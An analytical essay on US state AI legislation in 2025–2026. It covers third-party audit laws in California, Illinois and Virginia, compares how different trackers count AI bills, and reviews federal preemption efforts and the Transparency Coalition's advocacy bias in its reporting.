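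Bores's bill on training data, A6578, made less progress than the RAISE Act. In April 2025 both bills were in the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee. The RAISE Act is the only New York measure among the signed laws in the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026*, so A6578 had evidently not become law when the tracker's compilers drew up the list. Its status after that is unclear. New York's two-year session closes at the end of 2026, and a bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced under a new number.

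### California, Illinois and Virginia

California's two audit bills took about a year and a half to become law, and SB 813 changed almost completely. In April 2025, the Transparency Coalition described SB 813 as a bill under which the attorney general would certify private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which would then certify AI models and applications. These organizations would check whether a developer had reduced risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping human control.

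The legal defense that came with a certificate was developers' main reason to seek one voluntarily, and also the bill's most contentious feature. An injured person could have lost a case because a private body, which might depend on developers for its income, had approved the product before the accident.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved SB 813 by 10 votes to 0 on April 29, 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee did not pass it until January 22, 2026. By then the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced the attorney general's role with a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill now called the private bodies "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Later in 2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said in an analysis that the bill would cover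 both audits of whether a system complied with state law and audits against an "advanced safety standard".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Barcott's October 28 article for the Transparency Coalition, describes SB 813 as asking the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for IVOs. His paragraph on the two laws does not mention the attorney general, the commission or the liability defense. Those omissions are reasonable in a short summary of the final result, but the coalition's readers had last seen a quite different bill in the April 2025 update, and the article does not explain how the two versions are connected.

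The final law also seems narrower. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. This definition resembles the first kind of audit in the Assembly analysis but leaves out the second. The difference could matter a good deal, because an audit of legal compliance can be only as demanding as the law. If a model has a dangerous ability that no California statute addresses, an auditor could approve the company's controls without examining that ability.

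AB 1405 changed less. In April 2025, the coalition said the bill would create a public register of AI auditors and set minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct. The bill did not require audits or specify how to conduct them. The enacted law still centers on the register. Barcott writes that it prohibits any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting an AI audit. He doesn't mention that, according to Xinhua, the ban applies only to covered audits and begins on January 1, 2029, more than two years after the signing. The state must set up the register by the same date.

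The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two laws because national and international standards were still developing and California's standards might conflict with them. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

Barcott compares California with two other states. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, to have independent audits every year. They must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. Illinois has adopted the kind of audit that Bores first proposed for New York. Barcott's summary doesn't say when the audits start, but Engine gives the date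 as 2028.

So far, Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend how to license independent AI auditors, and Barcott expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The phrase "laid the foundation" in his headline fits Virginia and California, since neither state's new law requires AI developers to be audited, but it understates what Illinois has done, because audits will be compulsory there.

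## What the counts measure and how advocacy shapes the record

The Transparency Coalition's 2025 annual report draws on nearly 600 AI bills in 45 states. By late October, 73 of them, from 27 states, had become law. Some of these laws get little attention elsewhere, such as an Illinois law requiring human instructors in community colleges and an Arkansas law giving people ownership of what an AI system produces from their prompts. The coalition called the report "the most comprehensive analysis to date" of the year's state AI policy, but other trackers counted far more bills and laws.

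### Why the 2025 totals differ

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 1,208 bills and 144 laws for the full year, about twice the coalition's figures. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), the Future of Privacy Forum's main report for the year, counted only 210 bills in 42 states and reported that around 9 percent were enacted.

| Tracker | Cut-off in 2025 | Bills | Laws | Share enacted |
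|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Coalition | Late October | Nearly 600 | 73 | About 12% |
| MultiState | November 21 | 1,136 | 136 | 12% |
| MultiState | End of year | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Gluck and colleagues | October | 210 | 20, nine of them unsigned | 9.5% |

On the coalition's list, 73 of 600 bills became law, or 12.2 percent, and on MultiState's list, 144 of 1,208 did, or 11.9 percent. That is about one in eight bills on either list. If MultiState's list includes all of the coalition's bills, then 71 of the other 608 or so became law, again about 12 percent. The similar rates don't mean that the two lists contain the same kinds of bills.

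The cut-off dates explain only a little of the 71-law gap between MultiState's final total and the coalition's. MultiState added eight laws between November 21 and the end of the year, including New York's RAISE Act. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, wrote in Tech Policy Press that 39 states had enacted 121 AI laws by July 1, 2025. Although that was almost four months before the coalition's cut-off, at least twelve states with an AI law on his list had none on the coalition's.

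Most of the difference must come from what each tracker counts as an AI law. MultiState's definition is broad. Of its 144 laws, 27 impose no duties on anyone. These include a Mississippi law on a study task force and a Connecticut law that allows tests of self-driving vehicles. Another 22 bind only government, 67 deal with deepfakes, and 28 place specific duties on private developers or deployers.

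The coalition did not explain its own counting rule when it announced the report, but it probably left out many of MultiState's 67 deepfake laws. Its total was only 73, and it also reported new laws on chatbots in four states, health care in eight, and children's use of AI products in five.

Gluck and colleagues do state their rule for excluding bills. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, bills that change criminal statutes, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce development and public education. This rule excludes most deepfake bills.

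Their 9 percent is 20 of 210 bills, but governors had signed only eleven of the 20 and had yet to decide on the other nine. Counting only the signed bills gives 5 percent. In one passage, Gluck and colleagues describe the 20 as bills that directly affect the private sector. About 30 percent of the 210 bills concern government use, and excluding those would make the rate 20 out of roughly 147, or 14 percent. Elsewhere, though, they write that most of the enacted bills were about government use or state investment, so it is hard to say which calculation is right.

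These choices matter because politicians use the totals as arguments. David Sacks, as the White House's "AI czar", cited 1,200 state AI bills as evidence that fifty states were going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a research group focused on marriage and family, replied in an April memo that only 26 bills enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. MultiState's later figure of 28 is about 2 percent of the bills introduced. The institute is right that a count of bills greatly exaggerates how much states regulate. A count of laws also has limits, because a single California law can affect every major AI developer and companies have to track serious bills before they know which will pass.

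### The count for 2026

By July 1, 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws, according to Brennen, twelve fewer than by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted one fell by a larger share, from 39 to 29. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026), published two weeks earlier, reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite the president's warning. Brennen's totals don't support "increasingly" if it refers to the number of laws, though the new laws may well require more of companies.

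Barcott's midyear figures were bound to rise because ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session. One of them, California, enacted its two audit laws that September. In all of 2025, he counted 159 AI laws in 46 states. He lists data center laws separately, and combining the two groups would have given a total of 137 laws by July 2026.

Companion chatbots were the most common subject of AI bills that year. Legislators introduced more than 100 and enacted 14, so even these bills passed at close to the usual rate.

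The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, released a review of the year on December 1. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, wrote that nearly every state with a session in 2026 had introduced AI legislation, but gave no totals. CCIA and Eleveld's organization both lobby on the bills they count, and they describe the activity differently. CCIA presented it as a source of "increasingly fragmented requirements" for companies, while Eleveld, a year earlier, had presented the same kind of activity as lawmakers in both parties responding to public concern.

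### Reporting on bills the coalition supports

The Transparency Coalition's work on a bill can begin before the bill is introduced. In October 2024, the coalition reported that it was writing model legislation for lawmakers to introduce or adapt, and looking for sponsors in more than half a dozen states, including Washington, for the 2025 sessions. Its index of stories from spring 2025 lists its legislative updates beside a story about its own "team of AI experts" testifying in Sacramento.

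Readers benefit from coverage by people who work on a bill, because those people know its text and notice when legislators delete a clause. But they also want the bill to pass, and they have less reason to spend time on bills they had no part in or to explain the case against their own.

On March 24, 2025, Virginia Governor Youngkin signed HB 2124, which extends defamation law to AI-made content, and vetoed HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI. Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) discloses that the coalition supported both bills. It also gives readers a fair idea of Youngkin's reasons by quoting a full paragraph of his veto message. He argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and libel, and that the bill would most burden small firms without large legal departments.

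The wording is less fair. The story says that HB 2094 will "unfortunately" have to wait another year, and one heading claims that the technology lobby and venture capital "want zero rules for AI". But according to the text below that heading, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wanted any rules to apply to the businesses that deploy AI instead of to developers. That is a dispute over whom to regulate. The story does not quote the firm. Some of the coalition's vocabulary is ordinary, however. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) also described the bill as part of an effort to put "guardrails" on the industry.

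More seriously, the story leaves out the bill's critics who thought it was too weak. *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that consumer groups also opposed HB 2094. EPIC thought loopholes and exemptions would have made the bill "almost meaningless in practice". Anyone who read only the coalition's account would have thought the veto was a simple contest between the public and the technology industry.

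The coalition's story also has smaller factual problems. The coalition wrote that HB 2094 had passed "earlier in the month with bipartisan support". The legislature passed it on February 20, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination*, and by slim margins, according to Baker McKenzie's *Governor Youngkin Nixes Virginia AI Bill* (2025). A narrow vote can be bipartisan, but "bipartisan support" suggests a more comfortable result than the 51 to 47 vote in the House. The story also once misidentifies the vetoed bill as HB 2124, which Youngkin signed.

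### The moratorium and the case for a national standard

In May 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. Displacing state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The coalition campaigned against the measure while reporting on it.

Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, from June 2025, covers an open letter from 260 state lawmakers asking the Senate to remove the provision. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, led by Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota. They argued that states can respond to new harms faster than Congress, that state experiments can lead to better federal laws, and that the ban would halt laws that cover more than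 AI. They also said that Congress had failed for years to act on privacy and social media.

The coalition's article lists the coalition as an organizer of the letter, along with Encode, Common Sense and other groups. It quotes nobody who favored the moratorium. StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, covered the same letter and included supporters' argument that the moratorium would prevent fragmented regulation. The letter was good evidence that opposition crossed party lines, but it came from a small share of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators.

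On June 26, the Transparency Coalition (2025) called the moratorium a "10-year gag order" in a formal statement. It argued that the moratorium would remove protections against deepfakes, voice-cloning fraud and false election material, and that innovation would suffer because people would trust AI less. The coalition accepted that federal law would preempt state law once Congress had passed actual rules for AI, but it objected that the moratorium would remove the state rules and put nothing in their place. A few days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

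Supporters of a national standard focus on companies that sell the same product in every state. CCIA argues that definitions, duties and enforcement that differ from state to state raise these companies' costs and make it harder for them to develop new products. Megan Stokes, the association's state policy director, says a consistent national approach is "essential" to protecting consumers and to American leadership in AI.

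Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* raises a further concern for startups, arguing that the template shared by California, New York and Illinois may suit the largest developers but also affects the small companies that build on their models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants national rules that focus on the largest developers and give them "clear rules of the road".

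This case is strongest for laws about the models themselves, because a developer may spend heavily to train one model and can't sensibly train a separate one for each state. The case is much weaker for deepfake laws aimed at individuals, since Americans already live with criminal laws that vary from state to state. A national standard also helps consumers only if it imposes real duties on AI companies, and the 2025 moratorium imposed none.

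### Where preemption stands

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that, by November 2025, Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to pass preemption. On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order exempted certain subjects, including child safety, and Brennen thinks this may have steered states toward them in 2026.

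An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's other attempts to override state AI laws, none of which is a statute. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's original AI act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its act before any court had ruled on the question.

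Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported in June that the White House was also offering to support federal bills on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. Deciding whether to back that trade would be awkward for the Transparency Coalition, which puts children first but relies on the states to protect them.

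Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a separate draft, which Roll Call covered on June 4 in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject its preemption clause, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) by Michael Moore, a Massachusetts state senator who helped lead the effort. Moore said the clause would stop states from writing or enforcing laws on the development of any AI model.

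Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state laws that protect minors, govern deployers and users, or apply to everyone, so most of the deepfake and chatbot laws in the coalition's trackers would stand. The frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois are most at risk.

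On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would favor the states more. Under its "floor preemption", federal rules would set a minimum, and any state law that protects people more would survive. Illinois's required annual audits might then stand, depending on who decides which laws are more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects for her version, but Congress has not passed any of these proposals. For now, state AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

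### Whether disclosure is enough

An opponent of these bills could fairly object that the coalition helps write legislation, testifies for it and then reports on its progress in the tone of a news service. The coalition's best defense is that it is open about this. It said that it supported both Virginia bills and helped organize the lawmakers' letter. Anyone can also check the bill numbers and statuses in its entries against a legislature's website, and would quickly find the wrong bill number in the Virginia story.

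That defense works well for what the coalition publishes but not for what it leaves out. A reader who checked HB 2094's number and status would not learn that EPIC opposed the bill. The disclosures are also vague, since "supported" could mean anything from sending a committee a letter to writing the first draft of the bill.

Still, the coalition reports bad news. After backing the first draft of Texas's TRAIGA, it published a detailed account of how much weaker the second was. A group that wants stricter rules has reason to publicize such cuts, but the account was accurate enough to be useful to people who disagreed with the group. The known errors in bill numbers and dates seem to result from haste and don't consistently favor the coalition's side. Its bias is mainly in which bills it covers and whose objections it reports. It could correct much of this by naming each bill's main opponents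 and stating whether its own staff helped write the text.
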